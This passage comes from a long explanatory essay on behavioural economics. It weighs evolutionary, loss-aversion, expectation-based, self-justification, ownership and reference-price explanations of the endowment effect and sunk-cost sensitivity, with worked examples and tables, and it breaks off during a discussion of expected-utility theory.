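The 52% refers to differences between the 24 items. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 between an item's score and the size of its price gap. It doesn't mean that evolution explains 52% of the endowment effect, because the figure could have been the same if every price gap had been twice as large. It also doesn't mean that the score predicts which people will show the effect.

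Chance is an unlikely explanation. A single meaningless score would account for about 4% of the variation among 24 items on average. Six meaningless ratings, weighted separately by a statistical model, would account for about 26%, but Brosnan and Jones describe one score for each item.

The bigger problem is that ordinary economics predicts a similar pattern. Items that score highly for health and basic needs are often valuable and hard to replace, and Hanemann's analysis implies a large gap between selling and buying prices for such goods even if ownership has no effect on what people want. In the earlier example with the square root of wealth, the selling price was about 1.1 times the buying price for a good that mattered a little, and 2.3 times for a good that mattered a lot. Someone with $50,000 could ask for $1 million to give up lifetime healthcare but could not offer that much to buy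 it. Brosnan and Jones write that no other theory generates their predictions, but that seems wrong for this prediction. Researchers could ask people how easily they could replace each item, then test whether the evolutionary score still predicts the gap among items that are equally easy to replace.

The prices were also hypothetical. Brosnan and Jones cite earlier reviews that found similar gaps with real and hypothetical prices, but those reviews can't show whether the same is true for something like lifetime healthcare, which no experimenter could sell.

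### Uncertainty as a reason not to trade

Bruner, Calegari and Handfield (2020), in *The evolution of the endowment effect*, propose a different reason why a bias against trade could have been adaptive. In their model, animals are uncertain what objects are worth. If two animals want the same kinds of food and each can judge its own food better than the other's, an animal that is keen to swap probably has food that is worse than it looks. An animal that trades only when the other food seems much better will therefore avoid many bad deals, even if there is no theft.

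The model requires only a simple trading rule, so it could apply to animals that cannot reason about what others know. *The evolution of the endowment effect* also offers an explanation for why biologists rarely see the effect in exchanges between species. A plant that trades nectar for pollination needs something quite different from what the bee needs, so both usually gain and a bias against trading would only hinder the exchange.

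Brosnan and Jones object that uncertainty can't explain why the endowment effect is larger for some goods than for others, unless people are consistently less sure what those goods are worth. But such a difference seems quite likely, since most people have a better idea of what a book is worth to them than of what lifetime healthcare is worth.

The tokens in the Cornell markets also fit this explanation. Students traded them freely, which Jones and Brosnan take as a sign that abstract things produce less of an endowment effect than objects like mugs. They describe the tokens as exchangeable for mugs, but the experimenters had promised to redeem them for known sums of money. The tokens were therefore both less tangible than the mugs and more certain in value, and the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

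### Hunter-gatherers with and without markets

In a study published in 2014, Apicella and colleagues tested for the endowment effect among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in northern Tanzania. Some Hadza live where safari companies bring tourists and have more contact with markets, while others live in areas that are hard to reach. The Hadza with more market contact showed an endowment effect, but the more isolated ones did not. Geography largely determines which groups tourists visit, so the difference is unlikely to be just the result of people already attached to their possessions seeking out markets. The two areas could still differ in other ways.

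The online magazine Evonomics takes the study as a warning against testing only people in rich Western countries, then treating a pattern as universal and giving it an evolutionary explanation. The warning is fair, but the result counts only against an inborn tendency that appears whatever people's experience, because the isolated Hadza should have shown that too. There may still be an inborn tendency that needs some experience to bring it out, just as skin has an inborn capacity to tan but tans only in the sun.

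The Hadza result seems to be the opposite of what Jones and Brosnan's argument suggests, though. If reluctance to trade protects people from risky exchanges, and they can adjust it to the risk, it should be stronger where there are no shops or courts. A defender could reply that isolated Hadza mostly trade with people they know, while those who meet tourists and traders have more reason to worry about cheating. Researchers could test this by asking people in both areas to trade with a neighbour and with a stranger. Contact with markets might also teach people to think of things as private property, in which case culture would explain much of the effect.

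Brosnan and Jones respond that culture influences the size of the endowment effect but doesn't explain how it arose. These are separate questions, but for the theory to fit an effect in chimpanzees, none in isolated hunter-gatherers and a strong one in students, its defenders need to specify in advance which experiences bring out the tendency. They also need to explain why List found a weaker effect among sports-card dealers with long trading experience. Perhaps some contact with markets makes people more possessive, and extensive trading then makes them less so.

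### Making effort feel cheaper

*The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs* (Eswaran and Neary, 2013) proposes that the sunk cost effect evolved because of a conflict between two parts of the brain. An older motivational system responds mainly to what a person can see now, while the newer prefrontal cortex can represent rewards that are still far off. Suppose a woman has cleared and sown a field but must do a lot more work before the harvest. If an easier source of food appears, the older system may draw her away even when the harvest would be worth more. Eswaran and Neary suggest that natural selection partly corrected this by making the remaining work feel like less effort than it is.

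In their model, *l* units of further effort produce a harvest of *A* × *l*^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. *A* measures how productive the effort is, and it increases with the initial investment *K*. Each unit of effort really costs 1 unit of fitness but feels like γ (gamma) units. Once a temptation worth *T* appears, the woman multiplies what she still expects from the field by δ (delta), which is less than 1 and represents the older system's impatience. She finishes only if

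δ(*A* × *l*^α − γ*l*) > *T*

*K* does not appear in this comparison, because it is a sunk cost.

The table shows the results when α is ½, *A* is √40 and δ is 0.75. In each row, the woman puts in the effort that seems best to her.

| How costly a unit of effort feels | Effort | Harvest | True gain from finishing | Temptation that makes her quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (its true cost) | 10 | 20 | 10 | Above 7.5 |
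| 0.9 | 12.3 | 22.2 | 9.9 | Above 8.3 |
| 0.75 | 17.8 | 26.7 | 8.9 | Above 10 |

If effort feels as burdensome as it is, finishing is worth 10, but she will quit for anything worth more than 7.5. If effort feels 10% less burdensome, she works too hard and loses only about 0.1, but she resists temptations worth between 7.5 and 8.3 and gains at least 1.5 each time. Underestimating effort slightly therefore helps her if such temptations are common enough. Eswaran and Neary prove that in their model the best value of γ is always below 1. But a large underestimate can leave her worse off. When γ is 0.75, she works so hard that finishing is worth only 8.9, yet she turns down a temptation worth 9.5.

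The result depends on what natural selection could change. If it could have made the older system more patient, the conflict would have disappeared and nobody would have had to overwork. Eswaran and Neary assume that this impatience evolved for other reasons and stayed fixed. That is possible, since grabbing what is available may be useful in many other situations, but they do not show that impatience was harder to change than how unpleasant effort feels. The model requires only two systems that value the future differently, so it matters less that most neuroscientists no longer think of the human brain as a reptile's brain with newer layers on top.

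A more serious problem is that the model does not produce sunk-cost sensitivity in the strict sense. Suppose a second woman receives an identical sown field as a gift. She faces the same work and temptations and is just as impatient, so feeling that the work is easier would help her just as much. The model explains why people might persist with any long task, but not why having invested in one should make them persist more. A larger investment matters in the model only because it makes later work more productive, which is a future benefit. Even then, persistence need not increase steadily with the investment. In one of Eswaran and Neary's examples, the felt burden of effort first falls as *K* rises and then goes back up.

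One could repair the model by assuming that our ancestors rarely received half-finished projects as gifts. Having worked on something would then have been a reliable sign that it was a long task worth finishing, and natural selection could have tied the discount on effort to that sign. People would therefore persist more when they had made the investment themselves. This extension is reasonable, but it would not explain the earned-lottery experiment, in which many participants kept the worse lottery even though they had no work left to do.

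### Defending what one has made

Eswaran and Neary's second model comes closer to covering both effects. A producer makes something worth 100 and an interloper tries to take it. Each gets a share in proportion to his effort. If both perceive effort accurately, each puts in 25 units and gets 50, for a net gain of 25. Now suppose that one unit of effort feels like 0.8 units to the producer and 1.25 to the interloper. The producer puts in about 30 and keeps 61, while the interloper puts in 19 and gets 39. After subtracting actual effort, the producer gains 31 and the interloper 20. The producer also has more reason to produce, because he expects to keep more of what he makes.

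Natural selection would make the interloper timid because timidity leaves him slightly better off against this producer. An interloper who sensed accurately how draining effort is would fight harder, but much of the extra fighting would be wasted. This argument assumes that each side can see how determined the other is, and Eswaran and Neary point to evidence that people's faces reveal such things. If nobody could see the producer's determination, it would not discourage anyone, and he would just be putting too much effort into defence.

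In this model, people fight hardest for what they have produced, which resembles both honouring a sunk cost and overvaluing a possession. The model fits the finding that people were more likely to keep a lottery they had earned than one they had been given. It fits the mug experiments less well, because the owners had not made their mugs and nobody was trying to take them.

Eswaran and Neary also cite studies of animals defending territory, including a 1978 study of butterflies competing for patches of sunlight, in which the resident always won. Brosnan and Jones explain that later experiments found a simpler reason, which was that the resident had warmed up in the sun and could fight better.

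### Why a tendency evolved and how it works

Biologists distinguish a trait's ultimate cause, or why it evolved, from its proximate cause, or how it works in an individual. People like sugar both because energy-rich food used to be scarce (the ultimate cause) and because sugar stimulates receptors on the tongue (the proximate cause), and neither explanation replaces the other.

Jones and Brosnan complain that loss aversion explains the endowment effect only by renaming it, and cite a commentator who compared this to blaming rain on a rainstorm. The complaint is reasonable if loss aversion is offered as the ultimate cause, but loss aversion as a proximate cause is compatible with their own theory. If trading was dangerous, natural selection could have made people weigh losses more heavily or given them an instinctual pull towards whatever they were holding. Other primates may share either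 mechanism, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2006 that capuchin monkeys show loss aversion. Evidence that the endowment effect evolved is therefore not evidence that it is instinctual in the sense that Redish and colleagues intend. Finding the same behaviour in apes and people doesn't show that it is instinctual either, because, as Kanngiesser and colleagues point out, it may have a different cause in each.

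For sunk costs, the evolutionary explanation may conflict with the instinctual one. Redish and colleagues suggest that an instinctual system keeps a mouse waiting. In Eswaran and Neary's first model, the older system prompts a person to abandon her investment, and honouring sunk costs helps the newer system carry out its plans. The finding that stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex strengthened the sunk-cost effect fits their model better. But the two accounts may apply to different situations. A mouse in the wait zone can hear the countdown to its food, so a system that responds to immediate cues should encourage it to stay. The same system should encourage a person to leave when the harvest is months away and an easier meal is in sight.

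## What other explanations fit the two effects?

Most economists who accept that the two effects are real explain them with loss aversion, without assuming anything about instinct. *Losses, gains, and brains* (Rick, 2011) lists both among more than a dozen patterns that researchers have attributed to loss aversion, from organ donation to voters' preference for incumbents. The details differ for the two effects, and no single feature of loss aversion explains both.

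### Loss aversion

In the simplest version, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from what they have now, and multiply each loss by a weight λ (lambda) greater than 1. The lecture slides *Reference Dependent Preferences* derive the price gap from this. Let *u* be what having a mug is worth in dollars. A seller loses the mug and gains money, so she wants at least λ*u*. A buyer gains the mug and loses money, so she pays at most the sum whose weighted loss equals *u*:

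WTA = λ*u*

WTP = *u*/λ

If the mug is worth $3 and λ is 2, the seller asks for $6 and the buyer offers $1.50. A chooser, who gains something either way, should prefer the money once it exceeds $3. But in the first mug experiment with choosers, their prices were close to the buyers', while sellers wanted more than twice as much. Defenders of loss aversion therefore usually add that buyers do not treat money they meant to spend as a loss. The ratio of selling to buying price is then λ instead of λ², and the results imply that λ is a little over 2.

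Giving losses more weight than gains cannot by itself make anyone put more money into a venture when stopping is better on average. Suppose a woman has spent 90 on a venture and can pay 10 more for a 10% chance of getting 90 back. She is 90 down if she stops and, on average, 91 down if she pays. Doubling every loss turns these figures into 180 and 182, so stopping is still better.

The explanation also needs diminishing sensitivity, a second feature of the value function that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979. Losing 10 feels less bad to someone who has already lost 90 than to someone who has lost nothing. Suppose that a gain of *x* is worth √*x* and a loss of *x* is worth −2√*x*, and that the woman still measures gains and losses from where she stood before she spent anything.

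| | Stops or declines | Pays 10 for the 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Has spent 90 | −2√90 ≈ −18.97 | 0.9 × (−2√100) + 0.1 × (−2√10) ≈ −18.63 |
| Has spent nothing | 0 | 0.9 × (−2√10) + 0.1 × √80 ≈ −4.80 |

Both women face the same future, but only the one who has already spent 90 pays, which is sunk-cost sensitivity in the strict sense. However, this effect depends on a chance of winning the money back. If a project costs 10 to finish and returns 8 for certain, finishing deepens the loss, so it is the worse choice under any value function that ranks smaller losses above larger ones. A value function for money also can't explain why people kept the worse lottery they had earned.

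### Expectations as the reference point

These calculations all depend on the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that this point is what a person recently expected, not what she has. In their model, she gets ordinary utility from what she consumes, plus a feeling of gain or loss for each good and for money. Gains are weighted by η (eta) and losses by η × λ.

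They illustrate this with a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her, η is 1 and λ is 3.

- If she expected to buy them, going without is a loss, so the shoes count for 100 × (1 + 3) = 400. Each dollar she expected to spend counts for 1 + 1 = 2. She will pay up to $200.
- If she expected not to buy them, the shoes are a gain and count for 100 × (1 + 1) = 200. Each dollar is an unexpected loss and counts for 1 + 3 = 4. She will pay up to $50.

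At any price between $50 and $200, she will carry out whichever plan she expected to. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. If she knows the price in advance and picks the best of these plans, she buys only when the shoes cost less than $100, just as she would without loss aversion.

A student who has just received a mug presumably expects to keep it, so she is reluctant to sell. A sports-card dealer expects to sell his stock and feels no loss when he does, which explains why List found little reluctance to trade among dealers. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that Plott and Zeiler's procedures may have removed the gap by separating what people expected from what they owned.

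Most direct tests have gone against the theory. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, the experimenters treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely people were to end up with each. Expectations alone reproduced none of Knetsch's effect. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to vary what people expected and found no effect on how they valued a good. Goette and co-authors told 930 people that there was some chance of a forced exchange. The higher this chance, the less an owner can expect to keep her good and the more a buyer can expect to get it, so under the theory the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices should shrink and eventually close. But sellers' prices were higher than buyers' at every probability.

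Two later papers give reasons to keep the expectations explanation. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, suggests that people have to absorb a probability before it affects their behaviour. Adding visual and physical impressions of the probabilities to earlier designs made the results more favourable to the theory in an endowment experiment, but not in a second setting. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, first measured how each person weighed gains against losses, and found that many people were not loss-averse. Expecting to own a mug should make a loss-averse person less willing to give it up, and someone who gives gains more weight more willing, so an average over both could hide the response. People's responses did differ in line with their attitudes to gains and losses.

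This makes the null results weaker evidence against the expectations-based explanation. But it also weakens loss aversion as an explanation of the average price gap, because that gap is easiest to explain if nearly everyone is loss-averse.

### Mental accounts and waste

Thaler's idea of mental accounting is another way to explain the point from which people measure gains and losses. On this view, people open a mental account when they pay for something and dislike closing it at a loss. The account for a basketball ticket stays open until the game, so people add the cost of driving there to the price they already paid.

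With the value function above, suppose the pleasure of the game is worth 8 and the drive through the snow is as bad as losing $36. If the ticket was free, the drive counts for −2√36 = −12, and the man stays home. If he paid $100, the drive takes his loss from $100 to $136, which lowers its value from −20 to about −23.3. That drop of 3.3 is smaller than the pleasure of the game, so he goes, even though he can't get his money back. The calculation works only if he adds the drive to the price of the ticket but counts the pleasure of the game separately.

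Mental accounting also explains why only some losses matter. Eyster and colleagues imagine that the man got his ticket for free but lost $100 to an unusually high utility bill. Nobody would expect him to go out into a snowstorm because of the bill. They also cite a 2016 study by Imas, in which people took more risk after paper losses but less after realised ones, as one would expect if realising a loss closes the account. The idea's weakness is that researchers often decide which costs share an account after seeing what people did.

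Arkes offered the simpler explanation that people do not want to be wasteful. Eyster and colleagues object that this does not fit their example of the financial option, since letting the option expire wastes as much as leaving a game ticket unused. A defender could reply that going to the game at least uses what the money bought, while exercising the option only adds to the loss. That reply is reasonable, but it makes waste aversion a rule about using things up, which fits tickets and desserts better than half-built aircraft.

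### Justifying a past choice

People may also carry on because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Psychologists connect this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, new members of a reading group liked the group more if they had gone through an unexpectedly humiliating initiation.

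Eyster and colleagues turn self-justification into a model. A person makes a choice, learns something new and then chooses again. At the second choice, he maximises

(1 − γ) × *material utility* + γ × *rationalisation utility*

Material utility reflects a person's real tastes. To work out rationalisation utility, he picks a "rationale", a set of tastes that someone could plausibly have. He then compares what he has done with the best he could have done, given those tastes and what he now knows. Rationalisation utility is zero if he could not have done better and negative otherwise. The weight γ (gamma) measures how much he cares about justifying himself.

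In their version of the snowstorm, the game is really worth 180 to Bob and the drive −200, and he has paid 100 for the ticket. He can persuade himself that the game is worth anything from 0 to 400.

| | Material utility | Rationalisation utility, with the best rationale | Total if γ is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Go to the game | 180 − 200 − 100 = −120 | 0 | −90 |

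If he stays home, he can't justify buying the ticket, because he would have been 100 better off not buying it, however much he likes basketball. If he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth at least 300, which is enough to justify both the ticket and the drive. He goes whenever γ is above one-sixth. With a free ticket, he has no purchase to regret, so he stays home. Paying the utility bill doesn't make him go either, because he never chose to pay it.

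The model implies that options a person turned down can weaken the sunk cost effect. Suppose Bob could have bought a better, more expensive seat that would be worth more to a keener fan. If he now convinces himself that he adores basketball, he has to explain why he did not buy that seat. He should therefore exaggerate his enthusiasm less and be more willing to stay home. Neither loss aversion nor an instinctual pull towards the game obviously implies this, so it would make a good test.

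The existing evidence concerns responsibility. Eyster and colleagues report that Martens and Orzen (2021) found much larger sunk-cost effects in a laboratory when people had made the initial investment decision themselves. Guenzel (2021) studied corporate takeovers whose cost changed after the buyer had decided on the deal. When the cost rose, the buyer became less willing to sell the acquired business later, but this effect was much smaller if the chief executive who had led the deal had stepped down.

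*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* (Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer, 2018) suggests that the motive is a need to feel competent. In the experiment, 106 people could try to win money with a solution they had developed or with an alternative that had a better chance of winning. Most chose their own, and an exercise meant to prompt self-reflection made no difference. Their choice fits a need for competence, but they may also have felt attached to their own solution or trusted it more than the stated odds.

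### Other people's opinions and one's own memory

Reputation, unlike self-justification, requires an audience. McAfee and his co-authors apply the idea to relationships, where honouring sunk costs can show future partners that a person does not give up easily. Eyster and colleagues show that their equation can also describe reputation if the rationales are the standards by which a manager's boss would agree to judge her. Reputation probably matters in offices and marriages, but it does not explain the earned-lottery experiment well, because people chose online with no partner to impress and no project to defend.

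In Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics*, the forgetful manager's audience is in effect her own future self. She can later infer from a high initial cost that she had good reasons to invest, even if she has forgotten them, but only if she knew the cost when she decided. If the cost rises afterwards through bad luck, the increase is not evidence about her reasons, and she should ignore it.

People do seem to respond to price surprises that come after they have decided to buy. Guenzel found this in companies, and there are weaker signs of it in the theatre-ticket experiment and the counting game. Forgetfulness therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

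### How sunk costs feel

Several of these explanations assume that abandoning an investment feels bad. Dijkstra and Hong (2019) measured this feeling in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*. After reading each story, people rated how they felt from 1 (very unhappy) to 11 (very happy), then said what they would do.

Among students in Hong Kong, those who felt worse were somewhat more likely to honour sunk costs (r = 0.27). In a second study, 60 Americans responded to pairs of stories, one with an investment and one without, such as a dull hotel film that had cost $10.95 and a dull film that was simply on. They chose from 1 (carry on to the end) to 5 (stop at once). The average choice was 3.04 with an investment and 3.90 without, and the average ratings of their feelings were 4.41 and 5.11, respectively. People whose feelings differed more between the two kinds of story also tended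 to make choices that differed more.

These are correlations, and losing money would be unpleasant even if the feeling didn't drive the choice. The third study came closer to an experiment. Some of its 128 participants spent a minute thinking of reasons for each decision, while the rest were told not to think too much. Those who thought of reasons felt better (6.12 against 5.06) and honoured sunk costs slightly less, scoring 4.75 against 4.42 on a six-point scale where higher scores meant ignoring the investment. But thinking of reasons could have changed the choices directly rather than by changing how people felt.

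The fourth study is relevant to instinct because it made deliberation harder by having 134 people remember a pattern of check marks while they read and answered. The harder the pattern, the more their choices should depend on immediate feeling. The figures are average choices on the five-point scale used in the second study.

| | Easy pattern | Hard pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Story with an investment | 3.47 | 4.01 |
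| Story with little or no investment | 4.13 | 4.55 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 0.54 |

When people had to remember a hard pattern, their feelings predicted their choices in the investment stories about three times as strongly. But they were also more willing to stop in stories with and without an investment, and the difference between the two kinds of story hardly changed. Dijkstra and Hong conclude that freeing people's mental resources could protect them from the sunk cost fallacy. Their averages do not support this, since distracted people honoured sunk costs no more than others did.

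### Liking what one owns

The most direct challenge to loss aversion as an explanation for the endowment effect is the idea that people value a thing more because it feels like part of themselves. Psychologists call this psychological ownership or the mere ownership effect. Morewedge, Shu and two colleagues argued for it in *Bad riddance or good rubbish?* (2009), and a working paper by Shu, *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?*, describes the experiments in detail.

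The key test measured how much ninety students would pay for a mug, including some who already owned one. Those owners were not giving up a mug, so loss aversion implies that they should offer no more than buyers without a mug, and perhaps less, since a second mug is less useful than a first. If owning a mug makes people like it more, they should offer about as much as sellers ask.

| | Average price per mug | Average liking (1 to 7) |
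|---|---|---|
| Buyers with no mug | $2.47 | 4.06 |
| Sellers | $4.26 | 4.72 |
| Owners buying a second mug | $4.52 | 4.74 |
| Buyers of two mugs at once | $2.22 | 4.35 |

Owners offered as much for a second mug as sellers wanted for their only one. The last group shows that people did not simply want a matching pair. Rick points out that sellers and owners still faced different decisions, because sellers would leave with one mug or none, and owners with two or one. Each group also had only about 22 people. Even so, an aversion to giving something up does not easily explain the result. An instinct that adds value only to the object in one's hand does not easily explain it either, unless the added value spreads to other objects that look the same.

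In Shu's second experiment, 78 students set prices on behalf of future participants. Those who had a mug themselves chose an average of $4.61, and those without one chose $3.56. Whether the future participant would be selling or buying made no difference. But people may feel other people's losses less keenly than their own, so this was a weak test of loss aversion.

The students' ratings are somewhat inconsistent. Owners liked mugs more in the first experiment, but in the second they did not predict that others would like them more, and pen owners in Loewenstein and Kahneman's class did not rate pens as more attractive. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein provided better evidence in 1998, when they found that people valued a good more the longer they had owned it. A growing attachment would produce this effect, but a reference point that shifts the moment someone receives a mug would not.

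### Which thoughts come first

Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan published in 2007, explains the gap by the order in which people think of reasons. An owner first asks herself what is good about the mug, then what she could do with the money. A buyer starts with the money. The first set of thoughts makes the second harder to recall, so the owner thinks of more reasons to value the mug. When the researchers had sellers list the mug's drawbacks first and choosers list its attractions first, the endowment effect disappeared.

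This is good evidence that thoughts affect prices, because the experimenters controlled their order. It doesn't explain why owners normally think about the mug first. Carmon and Ariely suggested in 2000 that people focus on whatever they would give up. In their study of basketball tickets, the importance of the game had more effect on sellers' prices, while the tickets' retail price had more effect on buyers' prices.

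### Avoiding a bad deal

Sellers may ask high prices because they object to selling a mug for less than it costs in a shop, not because they mind losing it. In *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, Weaver and Frederick start from the observation that most people value most goods at less than the shop price, which is why they have not bought them. Someone who values a $6 mug at $3 would rather have $4 than the mug, but selling it for $4 looks like a bad deal because the shop charges $6. Buyers don't have this worry about offering $3, so they offer about what the good is worth to them, while sellers ask for more than it is worth to them.

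To test this, Weaver and Frederick changed the price that people had in mind.

| | Price mentioned | Average seller | Average buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of candy | $4.00, at a cinema | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Box of candy | $1.49, at a discount store | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Mechanical pencil | $2.29, on a sticker | $1.51 | $0.68 |
| Mechanical pencil | $0.79, on a sticker | $0.82 | $0.92 |

The sellers owned the same candy and pencils in both conditions, yet the gap was significant only when the price mentioned was high. The theory also implies that a very low reference price should lower buyers' offers. Weaver and Frederick found this with a ticket that had a one-in-three chance of paying $2.50. When they reminded people that the ticket would probably be worth nothing, or that it could pay as much as $2.50, sellers asked for about twice what buyers offered. The gap vanished when they mentioned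 the ticket's average value of 83 cents. The theory also explains the gap for lotteries better than an instinctual pull does, because nobody can physically hold a one-in-three chance.

Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, describes a hypothetical survey that asked participants why their own buying and selling prices differed. In it, 82.5% endorsed at least one reason to do with bad deals, and far fewer endorsed loss aversion. This is modest support for the bad-deal explanation, because people often do not know why they chose as they did.

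The wish to avoid a bad deal doesn't explain all the results. Knetsch's students were reluctant to swap whichever item they started with, but if the mug was worth more in the shops, swapping was a bad deal only for those who started with the mug. In Shu's study, owners offered $4.52 for a second mug while buyers offered $2.47, though the owners knew no more about its shop price.

### Stopping before the search begins

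Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, explain reluctance to swap without giving the owned good any extra value. They borrow a model of magnetism in which many small elements switch on and off and influence each other. In their version, the elements are the options. While a person is deciding, the options switch on and off at random, and the more appealing ones are more likely to stay on. As soon as exactly one option is on, the person chooses it.

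Someone who owns a Debussy recording and could swap it for an equally attractive Beethoven starts with one option already selected. That meets the model's condition for stopping, so she keeps the Debussy without comparing the two. This could explain why so few of Knetsch's students traded. It does not explain why sellers ask high prices for their mugs, because a seller filling in a price list has to decide at every price whether to sell, and so cannot keep the mug by default. An experimenter could test the model by taking the good back and asking the person to pick one of the two. The reluctance to switch should then disappear if the model is right, but would probably last for a while if it came from attachment to the good.

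### How the predictions differ

In the table, "same" means the effect should be as large as usual, and a dash means the explanation does not address the effect. Several entries are inferences, since the researchers did not discuss every case.

| Explanation | Good physically absent | Distracted chooser | Someone else's investment | Unexpected cost increase | Experienced trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
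| Instinctual value | Smaller | Larger, if she notices the cue | Little or none | None from price alone | Still present |
| Loss aversion, measured from what one has | Same | Unclear | Only if the loss feels like hers | Larger | Same, except for goods held for resale |
| Loss aversion, measured from expectations | Same | Unclear | Only if the loss feels like hers | Larger | Little or none |
| Avoiding waste | — | Unclear | Same | Larger | — |
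| Justifying a choice | — | Unclear | Little or none | Larger | — |
| Reputation | — | Unclear | Little or none | Depends on who gets the blame | — |
| Forgotten reasons | — | Larger, if she forgets more | Same | None, if it comes after the decision | — |
| Psychological ownership | Smaller, if it feels less hers | Unclear | — | — | Smaller |
| Order of thoughts | Unclear | Larger, if later thoughts drop out | — | — | Smaller, if she considers both sides |
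| Avoiding bad deals | Same | Smaller, if she forgets the usual price | — | — | Little or none |
| No need to compute | Same | Same or larger | — | — | Smaller, if she treats every offer as open |

Researchers have tested some of these predictions, and no explanation passes every test. Physical possession raised prices in Reb and Connolly's experiments, which fits both instinct and psychological ownership. But the gap between selling and buying prices also appears for lotteries, so it doesn't depend on having a good in front of you. The results on experienced traders favour expectations, bad deals and psychological ownership over an inborn attachment that trading doesn't change. A dealer values a card at what he can sell it for, so selling at that value never looks like a bad deal compared with the market price.

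The takeover study is the most informative on sunk costs because it covers both a surprise increase in cost and a change of chief executive. The increase had an effect, contrary to the theory of forgotten reasons, but the effect was much smaller under a new chief executive, contrary to a plain dislike of waste. Self-justification fits both findings. The instinctual valuation hypothesis fits the second but is harder to reconcile with the first, because a company's past spending is a number in its accounts, not something within reach. However, Guenzel could not assign chief executives at random, and a new one may differ from the old in many ways.

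Distraction is the least settled case. Dijkstra and Hong's memory task barely changed the sunk-cost effect, while the yellow button in Kazinka and colleagues' experiment removed it. For the endowment effect, Rick noted that researchers had yet to test loss aversion under mental load. *Reversing the endowment effect* later reported that limiting people's ability to compare options could reverse the effect, so that owners became keener to swap than to keep. The reversals occurred with undesirable options, and with desirable ones when the researchers changed what people expected. Loss aversion can in principle explain these reversals, as the paper shows, but an instinct to hold on to whatever one has would not.

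### Explanations at different levels

Some of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Loss aversion describes a pattern in people's choices, and an instinctual system could produce it. Some neuroscientists think that losses trigger a fear response that overrides calmer evaluation. The two people with amygdala damage who showed no loss aversion are evidence for this. Rick contrasts them with a 2007 brain-scanning study by Tom, Fox and colleagues, in which no region became more active as possible losses grew. Activity in areas including the ventral striatum fell more for losses than it rose for equal gains, as if one system valued both. People in the scanner could lose at most $20, compared with $50 in the amygdala study, so the possible losses may have been too small to trigger fear.

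Fear may cause loss aversion, but Redish and colleagues propose a slightly different cause, attraction to the mug. Fear of parting with a mug and attraction to it both raise the selling price, but only attraction should also raise what a buyer will pay while holding one.

Query theory could be compatible with either explanation. Rick notes that loss aversion may arise from the order of people's thoughts, and an instinctual pull could work through that order too, by making an owner think first of the mug in her hand. To test this, an experimenter could fix the order in which people list their reasons and vary whether they are holding the mug. If holding it still raised their prices, instinct or attachment would have to work in some other way.

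## Do the two effects refute expected-utility theory?

Whatever causes the two effects, economists have to decide how much of their standard theory to give up. In practice, they combine the rule for averaging utilities with several assumptions about people, and the effects are mainly evidence against those assumptions.

### Which assumptions fail

The averaging rule rests on an axiom about risk called independence. If you prefer Rome to Paris, you should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Paris and staying at home, because the two tosses differ only in the city you might visit. The behaviour of a fan with a paid-for ticket or a mug owner with a price list conflicts with other assumptions, but it can't show that independence is false, because neither person need face any risk.

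| Assumption | What it requires | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Future consequences alone matter | People with the same tastes and the same options choose alike, whatever happened before | Sunk-cost sensitivity |
| Consistency over time | A person carries out the plan she thought best, unless she learns something new | Some cases of both effects |
| Ownership does not change preferences | An owner and a chooser put the same price on a mug | The endowment effect |

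Honouring a sunk cost need not be inconsistent over time. Doody describes someone who finds opera dull, wants to learn to like it, and buys a ticket to make herself go. If she goes reluctantly, she is carrying out her plan. Someone who buys the ticket to keep the option open, intending to go only if she feels like it, departs from her plan if she goes just because she paid.

*Why choose wisely if you have already paid?* (Jessup, Assaad and Wick, 2018) describes the sunk cost effect as a violation of independence. That seems inaccurate, because a past payment lowers every possible outcome by the same amount, while the independence axiom concerns swapping one possible outcome for another. The woman with square-root utility in the first section satisfied the axiom and still chose differently after spending 90.

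Their experiments test the more basic principle that anyone who prefers more money to less should pick the bet most likely to win when the prizes are equal. In the larger one, 77 people each made 240 bets on a wheel with three colours. One colour covered 40% of the wheel and the others 30% each, and the prize was the same for all three, so the largest colour was always the best choice. One group played for free and could win 10 or 20 cents. The other paid 20 cents a spin for a chance to win 60 cents, or 40 cents for a chance to win 120, which made the average profit from the best colour the same in both groups. People who paid picked the worse colours more often, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

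No utility function for money can explain such a choice if more money is always better. But the experiment is weak evidence about sunk costs. The researchers subtracted the payments at the end, so people had not yet paid when they chose. Only the paying group could lose money on a spin, and that risk may have affected them more than the payment itself.

### Risks already borne

Economists often defend the averaging rule by arguing that anyone who breaks it will fail to carry out her own plans. Machina replied in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that this argument assumes the past can't matter.

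His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to one of them. Expected-utility theory doesn't allow this if the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", because the average of two equal numbers can't be higher than both. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If she considered only the future, she would have to accept this argument after every toss, and she would never hand over the treat.

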